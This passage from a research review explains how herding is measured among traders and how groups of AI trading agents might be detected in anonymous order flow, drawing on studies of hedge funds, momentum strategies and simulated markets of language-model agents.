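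They first tested whether one firm's trading predicted that of the others. Their statistical model measures time in trades rather than seconds, and predicts each firm's part in the next trade from the previous ten trades in the same stock. When a high-frequency firm bought with aggressive orders, other high-frequency firms tended to do the same soon afterwards. If every high-frequency firm had bought 100 shares in the previous trade, the model would predict about 50 extra shares of buying by the group in the next one. Among the banks, the effect was very small and not statistically significant at the 5% level.

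The contrast was sharper for net positions, which include passive trades. High-frequency firms tended to increase or reduce their holdings of a stock together, but when one bank bought, others tended to sell. Net positions are therefore the safer measure for agents that use passive orders.

Benos and colleagues then built a simpler measure, modelled on the standard one. For each stock and minute, they counted the firms that bought more than they sold with aggressive orders, then subtracted half the combined number of net buyers and net sellers. If eight firms are net buyers and two are net sellers, the result is 8 − 5 = +3. The measure ranges from −5, when all ten firms are net sellers, to +5, when all ten are net buyers.

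Using this count, they found that when the firms in either group traded in the same direction, prices moved that way too. Part of the move tended to reverse within minutes when the firms were banks, but not when they were high-frequency firms. Benos and colleagues conclude that the high-frequency firms were probably trading on the same correct information. They do not claim that one firm's trades caused another's, because firms reacting to a common signal a fraction of a second apart would produce the same pattern.

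The comparison group is worth copying because market conditions alone can't easily explain why one group showed more agreement when both traded the same stocks over the same months. A similar test for AI trading agents could compare accounts on one model with accounts on other models, or with conventional trading programs of similar size and speed. Benos and colleagues also measured agreement against a fixed share of one half, which avoids a serious problem with the standard measure.

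### When a group buys nearly everything

Suppose 100 agents each trade the same 500 stocks in a day, and 97 buy and 3 sell each one. Their order imbalance, counting traders, is (97 − 3)/100 = +0.94, which is close to unanimous. But the average buying share across all the stocks, p, is also 0.97, so the raw gap in every stock is zero. Subtracting the chance term of about 0.013 gives a standard measure of about −0.013, which would be read as no herding.

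The measure can even give the highest herding score to the stock on which the agents disagree most. If they split 50 to 50 on one of the 500 stocks, p barely changes and that stock scores |0.50 − 0.97| − 0.013, or about 0.46, by far the highest of all. The score makes sense as a measure of departure from usual behaviour, because something made 47 agents depart from theirs, but it would badly mislead anyone who read it as a level of agreement.

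Wermers's separate averages for buying and selling have a related problem. He splits stocks by whether their buying share is above or below p, to see whether funds herd more when they buy or when they sell. In this group, a stock that 90 of the 100 agents bought would be counted in the selling average.

Lakonishok and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, writing that they could say nothing about herding across the whole stock market because their data covered only funds that held at least 90% of their assets in shares. Such funds have little room to move in or out of the market. An AI agent may be able to sell everything and hold cash, so market-wide herding could be the most important part to measure. The example is realistic, since three models in one live record nearly always output "Buy". Sias's correlation has the same limitation because it also starts by subtracting each period's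 average.

One fix is to take p from outside the group. If comparable accounts had an average buying share of 0.51 that day, the gap in each stock becomes 0.46 and the chance term about 0.04, for a score of 0.42. If the agents trade a lot, the rest of the market is a poor comparison group because it has to sell the shares the agents buy, which tends to lower p and raise the score. Benos and colleagues fixed p at one-half, which is easier to apply but counts an ordinary inflow of money as agreement. Among Wermers's mutual funds, purchases made up 49% of trades in one listed quarter and 61% in another.

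The other repair is to keep the standard measure and report the group's market-wide order imbalance beside it. Here the pair is (+0.94, −0.01), which means the agents buy almost everything and show no particular agreement about which stocks to prefer. Tracking the imbalance over time also shows whether the buying persists. An imbalance that stays near +0.94 for months means buying is a standing habit, while a drop from +0.94 to −0.80 in an afternoon means the agents are leaving the market together.

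A group may also lean toward buying because some of its accounts can't sell. A new account that holds only cash has nothing to sell, unless it can sell borrowed shares. Such limits on selling can produce apparent herding among traders who decide independently. Wylie raised this objection to the standard measure in 2005, and Frey and colleagues accept that it has to be taken into account. An analyst can reduce the problem by counting only accounts that already held the stock and had cash to buy more, since those accounts could have either bought or sold.

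The choice of group can hide agreement too. Suppose 50 agents on one model buy a stock and 50 agents on another model sell it, and that each group buys half of all stocks on average. The 100 agents score −0.04 when measured together, but each group scores 0.44 when measured separately. Lakonishok and colleagues considered this possibility for growth and value managers and argued it would be harmless, because managers who trade with each other don't push the price. They may be right about the price, but detecting the effect of a shared model requires measuring each model's agents separately.

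### Counting traders or weighting by money

The standard measure counts traders. Lakonishok and colleagues considered this the right basis for measuring herding, but used dollars to measure pressure on prices. Counts and volumes can differ widely. In the London data, the correlation between the count of firms and the net volume of their aggressive orders was only about 0.25, both for high-frequency firms and for banks.

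Weighting by money requires a new chance term, because the binomial formula assumes accounts of equal weight. If one of ten accounts does half of the trading by value, chance alone produces an average gap of 0.25 in the money-weighted buying share, about twice the 0.12 for ten equal accounts. The simplest solution is to replace A with the average gap from a simulation. The analyst keeps each account's trade size, randomly marks each trade as a buy with probability p or otherwise as a sell, calculates the gap, and repeats this several thousand times.

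Whatever the weighting, the analyst has to decide what counts as one trader. Lakonishok and colleagues merged their 769 funds into 341 managers, because funds under the same manager usually had similar holdings. Accounts with the same owner should also be merged, so that a single decision isn't counted many times. Accounts that share a model but have different owners should stay separate, because the analyst wants to measure their agreement.

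Kremer and Nautz show how much skipping this step can distort the results. When they counted each institution once per day, the average score was 0.014. They then ignored the institutions' identities, treated every trade as coming from a separate trader and dropped small trades, as researchers with anonymous data often do. The average rose to 0.046. During the financial crisis, the anonymous score more than doubled, from 0.025 to 0.060, while the score based on identities rose only from 0.013 to 0.016. Dropping small trades may explain part of the difference, but an analyst who saw only the anonymous figures would have greatly overstated the rise in herding.

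### Minimum numbers and time windows

The score is uninformative when few accounts are active. With one active account and p at 0.5, the raw gap and the chance term are both 0.5, so the score is always zero. With two, it is +0.25 if they agree and −0.25 if they don't. Wermers required at least five active funds, reasoning that two or three funds trading the same way are hardly a herd. His average score stayed between 0.032 and 0.036 as he raised the minimum from five to 50. Kremer and Nautz also found that changing the minimum made little difference. A low minimum does more harm in comparisons between large and small groups of agents, because of the bias that Frey and colleagues identified.

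The minimum also limits how short the time window can be. If 20 agents react to the same report and place their purchases evenly over ten minutes, a one-minute window contains only two. With a minimum of five, the analyst would discard every window. A ten-minute window would catch all 20. Benos and colleagues chose one-minute windows for their count because a shorter window would often contain only one or two firms. They found broadly the same price effects with five-minute windows.

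Long windows, like quarterly holdings reports, miss positions that agents open and close within the window and treat trades made far apart as simultaneous. Kremer and Nautz's average score for German institutions rose from 0.014 with daily data to 0.023 with quarterly data, so the second error may have outweighed the first. The first error could easily be the larger one for agents that open and close positions within minutes.

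No single window suits agents that respond at different speeds, so an analyst should calculate the measure for several, such as ten seconds, one minute, ten minutes and one day. The analyst should choose the windows in advance and report every result, because picking the highest score afterwards would make independent agents look coordinated. Agreement that continues from one short window into the next should show up in Sias's correlation between different accounts, even when each window contains too few accounts for the standard measure to detect it.

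## Searching anonymous order flow for a known strategy

An analyst who has only the public trade record can't count how many accounts bought and how many sold. But an analyst who knows how a group of investors chooses its trades can work out which trades the strategy calls for and check whether the whole market's imbalance is in the same direction. Volpati, Benzaquen and colleagues (2020) did this for momentum investors in US stocks in *Zooming In on Equity Factor Crowding*. Their data come from real markets but end in 2018, years before language-model agents came into use.

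### Building the expected trades

Volpati and colleagues ranked stocks by past return and used the ranking to set the holding that a momentum investor, who buys recent winners and sells recent losers, would want if trading cost nothing. Since trading does cost something, they assumed that investors move toward this target gradually, so that the actual holding is a weighted sum of past and present targets:

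holding = A × Σ target × exp(−age / D)

Here A sets the size of the portfolio, age is the time since each target applied, and D sets how slowly the investor trades. The expected trade is today's holding minus yesterday's. Suppose D is three months and the target for a stock jumps from zero to 1,000 shares and stays there. The investor buys about 16 shares on the first day and owns about 630 after three months.

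This calculation uses past prices and a guess about investors' patience, D, but no real investor's trades. Volpati and colleagues tried a range of values for D.

They then calculated daily imbalances for about 1,600 US stocks from January 2011 to May 2018. They counted a trade as a buy if its price was above the midpoint between the best bid (the highest price offered by a waiting buyer) and the best ask (the lowest price offered by a waiting seller), and as a sell if it was below. They dropped trades at the midpoint. Comparing these buys and sells gives the aggressive imbalance, and counting shares instead of trades made little difference. They also calculated a book imbalance, which compares the number of shares waiting at the best bid and the best ask.

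The last step was to correlate the expected trades with each type of imbalance and average the result over all the stocks.

### Ruling out coincidence

Two unrelated series can look correlated if both change slowly. A momentum investor may keep buying one stock for months, and a stock's imbalance tends to persist from one day to the next. If a long spell of expected buying happens to overlap with one of actual buying, the correlation will be high even though neither caused the other. An ordinary significance test would treat every day of that overlap as independent evidence.

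Volpati and colleagues used block reshuffling to measure how large such coincidences could be. They cut the data into six-month blocks, shuffled them and calculated the correlation again. Expected trades from the spring of 2012 might then line up with imbalances from the autumn of 2016. The days inside each block keep their order, which preserves the slow movements, but the shuffling removes the real match in time between the strategy and the market. They repeated this 200 times and used the standard deviation of the resulting correlations to judge the original correlation.

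Shuffling single days would destroy the persistence and understate the noise. Longer blocks preserve more of the persistence but leave fewer blocks to rearrange. Seven and a half years, for example, contain only 15 six-month blocks.

### A correlation of about 1%

The correlation between expected momentum trades and the market's imbalance was slightly above 1% in size, well outside the range that reshuffling produced. It was strongest when D was three to four months. The result held across stocks of different liquidity, and when Volpati and colleagues looked only at stocks that momentum investors would buy or only at those they would sell.

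The figures in the paper are correlations, so the abstract's statement that momentum rebalancing "can explain between 1–2% of order flow" is easy to misread. The share of variance that one series explains in another is the square of their correlation, so a correlation of 1% explains only 0.01% of the variance. Explaining 1% would take a correlation of 10%. Nearly all of the daily variation in imbalance had other causes.

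The strategy was still much easier to detect in order flow than in prices. The correlation between the expected trades and daily returns peaked at about 0.2%, compared with 1.2% for order-flow imbalances. Because the number of observations needed for detection grows with the inverse square of the correlation, a search based on returns would need about 36 times as many.

The correlation with market-wide imbalances also grew after 2012, which Volpati and colleagues interpret as increased crowding. For each year they took the largest correlation across several values of D, which inflates every year's figure but shouldn't by itself create an upward trend. More seriously, the size of the correlation depends on how momentum investors trade as well as how much. These investors could have produced the same growth by changing the type of order they used, without putting more money into momentum.

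### Why the correlation was negative

The correlation with the aggressive imbalance was negative. On days when momentum investors should have been buying a stock, aggressive sellers were slightly more active than usual. The simplest interpretation is that traders were betting against momentum, but Volpati and colleagues thought this unlikely because such bets aren't profitable over several months.

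Their explanation is that momentum investors mostly use passive orders, so their purchases count as aggressive sales. Waiting buy orders add shares to the bid side, so this explanation implies a positive correlation with the book imbalance, which they found. They also cite earlier research in which a large fund manager executed 80% of its volume with limit orders.

They checked the explanation against the Ancerno database, which covered about 10% of daily US trading volume between 1999 and 2014. Its labels let them group institutions' trades into metaorders and see whether each institution had decided to buy or sell, regardless of order type. These decisions were clearly positively correlated with the expected momentum trades. Institutions were therefore trading with momentum, even though aggressive trades tended to go against it.

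The check is persuasive about direction but doesn't directly show that the institutions used passive orders. It also can't confirm that crowding grew, because the correlation in the Ancerno data was noisy but fairly stable, and those data end in 2014, before most of the period when the market-wide correlation was rising.

The check failed for two other well-known strategies, which were buying stocks that are cheap relative to book value and buying small companies while selling large ones. Market-wide imbalances gave results similar to those for momentum, though weaker for the small-company strategy. In the Ancerno data, the correlations were barely significant and had the opposite sign from those for momentum. An analyst with only the anonymous data might have concluded that institutions were crowding into all three strategies.

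The passive-order explanation also depends on what the sellers would have done otherwise. If a momentum investor's waiting buy order attracts an aggressive sale that would not otherwise have happened, the day's imbalance falls. If the seller would have sold to another waiting buyer anyway, the momentum investor only replaces that buyer and the imbalance doesn't change. A group of AI trading agents that uses both aggressive and passive orders could therefore produce a positive correlation, a negative one or none.

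### Counting orders that wait or disappear

Part of the problem is that the aggressive imbalance ignores orders until they trade. Cont, Kukanov and Stoikov (2011), in *The price impact of order book events*, proposed a wider measure that includes waiting and cancelled orders. At the best bid and ask, it is

new bids − cancelled bids − aggressive sales − new asks + cancelled asks + aggressive purchases

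They call this order flow imbalance. It is a number of shares, so unlike the order imbalance used so far, it doesn't run from −1 to +1.

Suppose an agent places a passive order for 500 shares at the best bid, and a seller trades against it a minute later. The aggressive imbalance counts only the sale, as −500 shares. The wider measure counts +500 when the order arrives and −500 when it trades, so over the whole minute the agent's purchase registers as neither buying nor selling. An analyst using ten-second windows would see the buying interest when the order arrived.

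The wider measure also registers agents that stop supplying liquidity. If 50 agents each cancel a bid for 200 shares, the result is −10,000 shares even if nobody trades.

In data on 50 US stocks from April 2010, Cont and colleagues found that their measure of order-flow imbalance explained 65% of the variance of price changes over ten-second intervals, compared with 32% for the imbalance of aggressive trades. Some of that 65% arises by construction, because an order that improves the best price changes both the measure and the price. When they removed such events for some of the stocks, the figure fell to between 35% and 60%. The data contained about 40 quote updates for every trade, so studies based only on trades leave out most of the activity.

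Cont and colleagues were explaining price changes rather than searching for a strategy, and their measure's tight link with prices is a disadvantage for detection. If the expected trades come from a news report that also moves the price, they will probably be correlated with the measure whether or not any agents are trading. The measure works best alongside the aggressive imbalance, since a group that switches from aggressive to passive orders should affect the two differently.

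### When the correlation changes sign

*Is Trend Still Your Friend?* (Kurth, Eisler and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to trend-following funds, which buy futures contracts that have been rising in price and sell those that have been falling. Kurth and colleagues calculated the funds' expected trades from moving averages of past prices and scaled them to the estimated size of the industry. By this estimate, the funds accounted for less than 1% of trading volume. For 53 contracts, the researchers could also compare the expected trades with order-flow data.

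The correlation between the expected trades and the aggressive imbalance changed sign abruptly in 2015, when aggressive trades began, on balance, to go against the trend. Kurth and colleagues leave open whether trend-followers had changed how they executed their trades or traders who bet on reversals had become more aggressive. Deciding between these explanations would require data like Ancerno's, in which the direction of a decision doesn't depend on the type of order.

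The correlation with the book imbalance had already changed sign around 2010, mainly for short-term trends. Before then, when trend-followers were expected to buy, there were more contracts at the best ask than at the best bid. Afterwards, there were more at the best bid. This may be because market makers became less willing to trade with trend-followers, or because trend-followers started placing more passive orders themselves. The pattern also differed between commodities, currencies, bonds and stock indices.

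An analyst who assumed the correlation's sign was fixed could miss a group entirely. If the correlation is +1% for five years and −1% for the next five, the ten-year average is zero. Calculating the correlation separately for shorter periods avoids this but leaves less data for each estimate.

Investors may also stop using the strategy. Kurth and colleagues argue that trend-followers largely stopped trading short-term trends in contracts whose minimum price step is small relative to their volatility. A researcher can still calculate the trades such a strategy would make, and these may correlate with order-flow imbalance even though few investors are making them.

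### How small a group could the test find?

The arithmetic in this part is an illustration, not a result from either study. For a test at the 5% significance level to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r, the number of independent observations must be about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / r)²

At r = 0.01 this is about 78,000 stock-days, where one stock-day is one stock on one day.

The size of the group behind such a correlation depends on how much imbalances normally vary. Volpati and colleagues give a standard deviation of about 0.1 for the daily imbalance in shares. Suppose a group makes a fraction f of a stock's trades, always aggressively and in the direction of the signal, which is equally likely to be buy or sell. The group adds f to the imbalance on buying days and subtracts f on selling days, so the correlation is about f / 0.1. For a correlation of 1%, the group therefore needs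 to make only 0.1% of trades.

| Correlation | Variance explained | Independent stock-days needed | Group's share of trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0025% | 314,000 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 78,000 | 0.1% |
| 3% | 0.09% | 8,700 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 1% | 780 | 1% |

With 1,600 stocks, 78,000 stock-days is about ten weeks of data. In practice the test would take much longer, because neighbouring days resemble each other and stocks tend to move together. If 20 stock-days contain only as much information as one independent observation, the analyst needs almost four years of data. On the same assumption, the analyst could detect a correlation of about 2% with one year of data but would usually miss one of 1%, which is a reason to be cautious about any single year's figure in a series of annual correlations.

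The table also assumes that the group uses only aggressive orders. If half of its trades are passive, and each passive purchase attracts an aggressive sale that would not otherwise have happened, those sales offset the group's aggressive purchases. The group then doesn't show up in the aggressive imbalance, however large it is.

Agents that trade quickly may also be harder to detect in daily data. Suppose agents make 1% of the trades in the ten minutes after a news report and none at other times. If those ten minutes contain 5% of the day's trades, the agents make 0.05% of trades over the whole day, for a correlation of 0.5%. If trade directions are independent from moment to moment, the imbalance varies about 4.5 times as much in the ten-minute window, but the agents' share there is 20 times as large. The correlation rises to about 2.2%, which cuts the number of observations needed by a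 factor of 20. Timing also mattered in the futures data, where Kurth and colleagues found that the first fifth of the day's volume often behaved differently from the rest.

### Using the models to generate expected trades

The rules for momentum trading are published, but an outsider doesn't know what strategy an AI trading agent follows. The closest substitute may be the underlying model, since anyone can query many of the models that agents might use. An analyst could give each model the news that agents are likely to receive, prompt it to choose between buying, selling and holding, and use its choices in place of the expected momentum trades. The rest of the method would stay the same.

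No published study appears to have used this method to look for AI trading agents in anonymous order flow. The closest precedents are studies of people who use chatbots.

Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, looked for signs of ChatGPT use in the quarterly holdings reports of 644 hedge fund companies. They gave ChatGPT the transcripts of companies' earnings calls and asked it 14 questions, such as how the company expected its revenue to change. Each answer became a score from −1 to +1. They then tested whether these scores helped explain how each fund changed its holdings, beyond what five standard variables, such as company size and past return, could explain.

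Adding 14 variables improves the fit even if they are pure noise, so Sheng and colleagues counted a fund as a generative AI user only if the improvement was significant at the 1% level. Before 2021, about 3% of funds passed the test. Chance would account for one percentage point of that, and they attribute the other two to funds whose strategies happened to resemble ChatGPT's answers. After subtracting these false positives, they estimate that 21% of hedge funds used generative AI in 2022, more than 40% in 2023 and nearly 60% in 2024. Their survey of fund managers showed a similar trend.

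The 2022 figure looks high for a product that launched on 30 November of that year. Sheng and colleagues point out that programmers could already use the underlying model in March. But interest rates and other things also changed in 2022, and these changes could have led funds to pay more attention to earnings calls. The study also tested each fund separately by name, which the proposed search could not do.

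Another study came closer to working with anonymous trades. According to Koziatek (2025), in *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors*, Xiumin Martin and three co-authors used ChatGPT to measure the sentiment of 19 years of earnings calls and compared it with the trades of retail investors and short sellers. Retail trades began to align with this sentiment almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, and the alignment nearly disappeared during outages. Short sellers' alignment decreased over the same period, according to the abstract in Renmin Business School's *AI (ChatGPT) Democratization and Trading Inequality* (2025). So a model's answers can have a detectable effect on a large group's pooled trades, even when nobody knows which members used the model. However, the researchers could separate retail trades from the rest, and there is no such category for trades by AI agents.

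### Weak points of the proposal

The analyst can't see the agents' instructions. Lopez-Lira's simulated agents kept to the strategies they were given, so two agents on one model may take opposite sides if one is told to follow momentum and the other to buy cheap stocks. The analyst could try many plausible instructions, but each one adds a chance of a false positive. Five models with 20 sets of instructions each give 100 series of expected trades, of which about five would pass a 5% test by chance. Tightening the threshold to 0.05% corrects for this, but raises the number of independent stock-days needed to detect a 1% correlation from 78,000 to about 187,000.

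Agents may also have private data. An owner might supply paid research, and every agent has data on its own holdings, which limit what it can sell. The analyst's copy of the model would lack this data, so its answers could differ from the agents' trades. If its answers match the agents' real direction 75% of the time, the correlation is 0.5. The measured correlation with the market's imbalance is then half as large as it would be with a perfect match, and the analyst needs four times as much data to detect it.

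Public news comes in different versions, and the wording can change which way agents trade. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, placed 15 agents using three small open-weight models in a simulated market and varied the wording of corporate announcements. Given a factual announcement of layoffs, the agents submitted 54 more sell orders than buy orders across 30 runs. Given a version that added explanation, they submitted 55 more buy orders than sell orders. An analyst who used one newswire's text while the agents read another's could therefore predict the wrong direction.

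That experiment changed the text's length and social cues as well as the explanation. In a later test, Li and Bandyopadhyay kept the facts the same and added one favourable and one unfavourable comment. Net buying in the main sample fell from about six shares per market to roughly zero. Larger models may be less sensitive to wording than the small ones in this artificial market, but an analyst should still test several versions of each report. "Hold" answers also matter, because the wording affected whether agents traded at all.

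Owners switch models and vendors update them, so asking today's version about last year's news may not reproduce last year's trades. Open-weight models are easier to study because the analyst can keep the exact files, though an owner may have trained their own copy further. For hosted models, the safest approach is to collect answers as the news appears and store them with the date and model version.

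Collecting answers live also keeps the model from using memories of what happened next, which it may have learned in training if the news is old. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, the title of a 2026 paper on language-model agents that trade around earnings and bad news, describes this danger. Such memories could create a false detection. Volpati and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.2 between a stock's order-flow imbalance and its return on the same day. If memory gives the model's answers a correlation of 0.05 with that day's return, the answers will have a correlation of about 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 with the imbalance, even if there are no AI agents in the market. Current news can have a similar effect without any memorization, since good news attracts buyers of every kind.

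Random outputs are easier to deal with because they can be averaged. Li and Yu (2025), in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, asked ten models survey questions about sustainable investing and averaged 100 answers from each model to each question. The same approach could turn a model's answers into an expected trade. If the model chooses to buy 60 times and sell 40 times, the expected trade is +0.2. With 100 answers, the margin of error is still about 0.2 either way, so detecting weak preferences takes more answers. The average is a good guide to what many independent agents would do in total, but a poor guide to what any one of them would do. Collecting 100 answers for each of 1,600 stocks would also take 160,000 requests a day for one model and one set of instructions.

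If a model nearly always gives the same answer, its expected trades vary too little to be usefully correlated with order flow. In one run in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, 263 of 270 trades were bets that the price would rise. For such a model, the analyst would have to use differences in trade size or in how often the model holds.

News also provides fewer observations than momentum does. The 1,600 companies in Volpati and colleagues' data would hold about 6,400 quarterly earnings calls a year. If these were independent, one year would be enough to detect a correlation of about 3.5%. Agents would produce that correlation by making 0.35% of the trades on those days, if all their trades were aggressive and in the predicted direction. Adding other kinds of news would help if agents trade on it.

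Before using the method on anonymous data, researchers could test it on accounts whose models are known, such as those in the Alpha Arena contest. They would give the same models similar instructions and market data, then measure how often their answers matched the accounts' real trades. A match rate of 75% would be encouraging. At 55%, the correlation between predicted and actual direction would be only 0.1. Finding a group that made 0.1% of trades would then take about 7.8 million independent stock-days, or more than 19 years of data on 1,600 stocks.

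## How similarly AI agents trade

Detecting AI agents in order flow requires an estimate of how often they take the same side of the same stock, whether they run on the same model or different ones. The evidence comes from experiments that asked models for recommendations, had agents trade with pretend money, or simulated markets. Estimates of agreement range from about one pair in nine to nearly 100%, partly because some experiments gave the models far more freedom than others.

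### Three models that nearly always say Buy

Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek for a daily call on each of 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly technology companies, from February to November 2026. The models placed no orders and did not communicate. Zhang called the market calm if the Nasdaq-100 index had not fallen over roughly the past month. In calm markets there were 100 cases in which all three models made a call on the same stock, and all three said Buy in 97 of them. After a fall, the share of unanimous Buys was 95.6%.

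Zhang then checked whether each stock moved in the predicted direction over about the next month. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.96. The formula for the effective number of independent traders then gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.96), or 1.03 independent voters. A majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as the average single model. A majority vote of three independent models with the same accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.

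The error correlation of 0.96 is weaker evidence of shared judgment than it looks. When all three models choose Buy, they are all right if the stock rises and all wrong if it falls. If two models independently chose Sell at random for 2% of stocks and Buy for the rest, and 60% of stocks rose, their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.92. Most of the 0.96 therefore comes from how often the models choose Buy.

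Cohen's kappa corrects for this habit. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the maximum possible value of that difference. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Zhang reports an average kappa of 0.64 overall, 0.66 in calm markets and 0.86 after a fall. With 0.64 instead of 0.96 in the formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent voters.

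Even that figure depends on very few cases. In the 100 calm cases, the models all output Sell once and split twice, with DeepSeek apparently the only one to output Sell both times. Claude and DeepSeek therefore agreed on 98 cases, compared with about 96 expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.49. If Claude and Gemini had output Buy in the one case where all the models output Sell, the kappa of each with DeepSeek would have been zero.

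Zhang also excluded holds, so the 97% figure leaves out the most common kind of disagreement, in which one model sold while another stayed out. DeepSeek issued 205 Sell calls over the whole record, and at least 171 of them came when one or both of the other models made no call on that stock.

However, the models tended to act on the same stocks at the same time. Zhang's tables cover 3,398 combinations of stock and day, of which Claude made a call on 879, Gemini on 544 and DeepSeek on 609. If each had chosen independently when to make a call, all three would have made one on the same stock and day about 25 times, but they did so 161 times. Some stocks probably attracted more calls from every model, but for the purpose of detection that is also a kind of agreement.

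Claude said Buy in nearly 100% of its calls in calm markets and 98% after a fall, so a detector has almost no variation in direction to correlate with anonymous order flow. The timing of Claude's calls varies more. DeepSeek's share of Buys fell from 82% to 68%, which makes agents that follow it easier to track. These results come from one person's prompts and stock list, and from recommendations that no agent had to carry out.

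### Agents that choose their own stocks

Agreement is much lower when agents can pick from the whole market. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 agents $100,000 each in pretend money and let them trade at live US prices for seven days in October. The agents used models from four families and worked in groups of ten. Each family had one group whose members could not communicate.

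Two isolated agents on the same model placed at least one order in the same stock and direction on 11% of mornings, compared with 21% for pairs that could communicate. Excluding a fund that tracks large US companies, the average overlap between two portfolios in the isolated groups was 18% for Opus, 14% for DeepSeek and 8% for Grok. Agents on the fourth model, Sol, were alike mainly in keeping most of their money in that fund.

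Even with an average this low, every agent can buy the same stock. All 50 Opus agents bought the chipmaker TSM, 46 of them on the first day, and five isolated ones bought at the same price in the same second. In the isolated groups, all ten Opus agents bought it, compared with five of ten DeepSeek agents and two of ten Grok agents. A detector that averages over thousands of stocks could miss this, while one that looks for a few extreme stocks at the market's opening would have a better chance of catching it.

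Every account started with cash and had nothing to sell, so the direction of those first trades is weak evidence that the agents trade alike. Their choice of stocks is better evidence, but the agents shared instructions and research tools and may have retrieved the same documents. The figures therefore measure the combined effect of the model and its inputs.

### Installed models and active models

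Li and Bandyopadhyay built a simulated market with only one stock, so the agents don't choose between stocks. The 15 agents are split equally among three model families, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Each agent starts with cash, up to five shares and a mandate such as preserving capital or trading opportunistically. It sees the price, the news and its own holdings, and may buy, sell or hold. A large supply of standing orders keeps the price almost still, so the agents have little to react to except the news.

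Li and Bandyopadhyay ran each wording of an announcement 30 times, which gave each family 150 decisions per version. Besides the layoffs, they tested an announcement of a share issue that would raise the number of shares by about 30%. The longer versions added interpretation and accounts of other traders' reactions.

| Announcement | Mistral, buys / sells | Qwen, buys / sells | Llama, buys / sells | Net orders |
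|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs, factual | 21 / 0 | 5 / 67 | 7 / 20 | 54 sells |
| Layoffs, explanatory | 112 / 0 | 9 / 51 | 4 / 19 | 55 buys |
| Share issue, factual | 12 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 6 / 46 | 26 sells |
| Share issue, interpretive | 40 / 0 | 0 / 66 | 10 / 13 | 29 sells |

In the layoff case, the market switched from net selling to net buying although no model family changed sides. Under both wordings, Mistral's agents only bought, and Qwen's and Llama's mostly sold. The explanatory wording raised the share of Mistral's agents that traded from 14.0% to 74.7%, and Mistral's share of all orders from 17.5% to 57.4%.

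Mistral made up a third of the installed agents throughout. A family's share of the orders, its active share, is

active share = installed share × participation rate / average participation rate

where the participation rate is the fraction of agents that trade. With the explanatory wording, 74.7% of Mistral's agents traded and the average was 43.3%, so Mistral's active share was (1/3 × 74.7%) / 43.3%, or about 57%. If a new wording doubled every family's participation, the number of orders would double but the active shares would stay the same. They change only when families respond in different proportions.

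Across the four versions, installed shares differed from the make-up of active orders by 18 to 45 percentage points. So a regulator with a perfect register of which model each account uses would still not know which models were behind the day's trading. It would have to link the register to orders and recalculate the shares for each event.

### When opposite groups cancel out

The share issue shows that net orders can stay nearly flat while the mix of model families placing them changes. With the factual wording, Llama placed 52 of the 66 orders, and Qwen's agents hardly traded. With the interpretive wording, Qwen added 66 sell orders and Mistral added 28 buy orders, while Llama's net selling fell by 37 orders. These changes nearly cancelled out, and net selling rose only from 26 orders to 29.

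Li and Bandyopadhyay measure the cancellation by dividing the absolute change in net orders by the sum of the absolute changes for each family. The ratio is 1 when all the families' orders change in the same direction and 0 when the changes cancel completely. It is 3/133, or 0.02, for the share issue and 109/113, or 0.96, for the layoffs.

The new wording of the share issue had almost no effect on net orders, but the total number of orders nearly doubled, from 66 to 129. A detector should therefore track volume as well as imbalance, although volume also rises whenever ordinary investors disagree about the news.

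Agents from a single model family can place orders in only one direction on news that produces both buying and selling in a mixed market. Using the interpretive announcement, Li and Bandyopadhyay replaced all 15 agents with Mistral agents, then with Qwen agents, and counted orders over three rounds. The Mistral agents placed 159 buy orders and no sell orders, and the Qwen agents placed 215 sell orders and no buy orders. Both markets were completely one-sided in all 30 runs. The mixed market produced 52 buy orders and 81 sell orders, for an imbalance of −0.22, and was completely one-sided in only four runs. If the owners of the Mistral and Llama agents had switched to Qwen, the imbalance could have moved from −0.22 to −1 on the same news.

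Pairwise correlation is also misleading for a single event. Two Qwen agents that both sell after every version of an announcement agree completely, but the correlation between their directions is undefined because neither varies. An analyst has to compare them across different events, including some in which Qwen's agents buy.

Agents in a family may have held different opinions even though their orders were one-sided. A human scorer read the reasons ten Mistral agents gave for holding after the share issue and classified seven as bearish. All the Mistral agents that traded were buying. Agents with a negative view seem to have stayed out rather than sold, but seven explanations are little evidence, and a model's stated reason may not be its real one.

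### A larger test with new announcements

Thirty runs per version is a small sample for general claims, so Li and Bandyopadhyay preregistered their later test. It added a favourable or an unfavourable comment to otherwise identical announcements of six new events, including a customer contract, a patent licence and the sale of a division. They ran 1,500 matched pairs of markets for each event, then repeated the test with independently written texts.

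The added comments changed the families' active shares in both samples by far more than chance would explain. On average, they shifted 21% of active decisions from one family to another in the main sample and 14% in the repeat. But the same families gained and lost in both samples in only three of the six events. For the sale of the division, for example, Qwen's share rose by 18 points in one sample and 21 in the other. For the patent licence, Llama's and Qwen's shares each rose in one sample and fell in the other. An analyst can expect wording to change which models trade, but can't assume that a pattern from one announcement will hold for the next.

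The comments affected net orders more consistently. They reduced net buying in all six events of both samples, mainly because agents placed fewer buy orders. The families' changes mostly reinforced one another, with a ratio of at least 0.76 in 11 of the 12 cases. Near-complete cancellation, as in the share issue, may therefore be unusual, but because it can happen, a flat imbalance does not prove that agents are acting independently.

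The comments made the texts longer, and length alone might explain part of the effect. The models were also small and old by the standards of late 2026, but newer models won't necessarily make more diverse decisions. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that decisions became more correlated as models became more capable.

### Little imitation, high correlation

Ren and colleagues write that evidence on herding among language-model agents "points in different directions". They contrast simulations in which similar prompts produced correlated trading with Federal Reserve experiments in which agents herded less than people. Much of this conflict comes from two meanings of herding, since the Federal Reserve study measured imitation rather than correlated trading.

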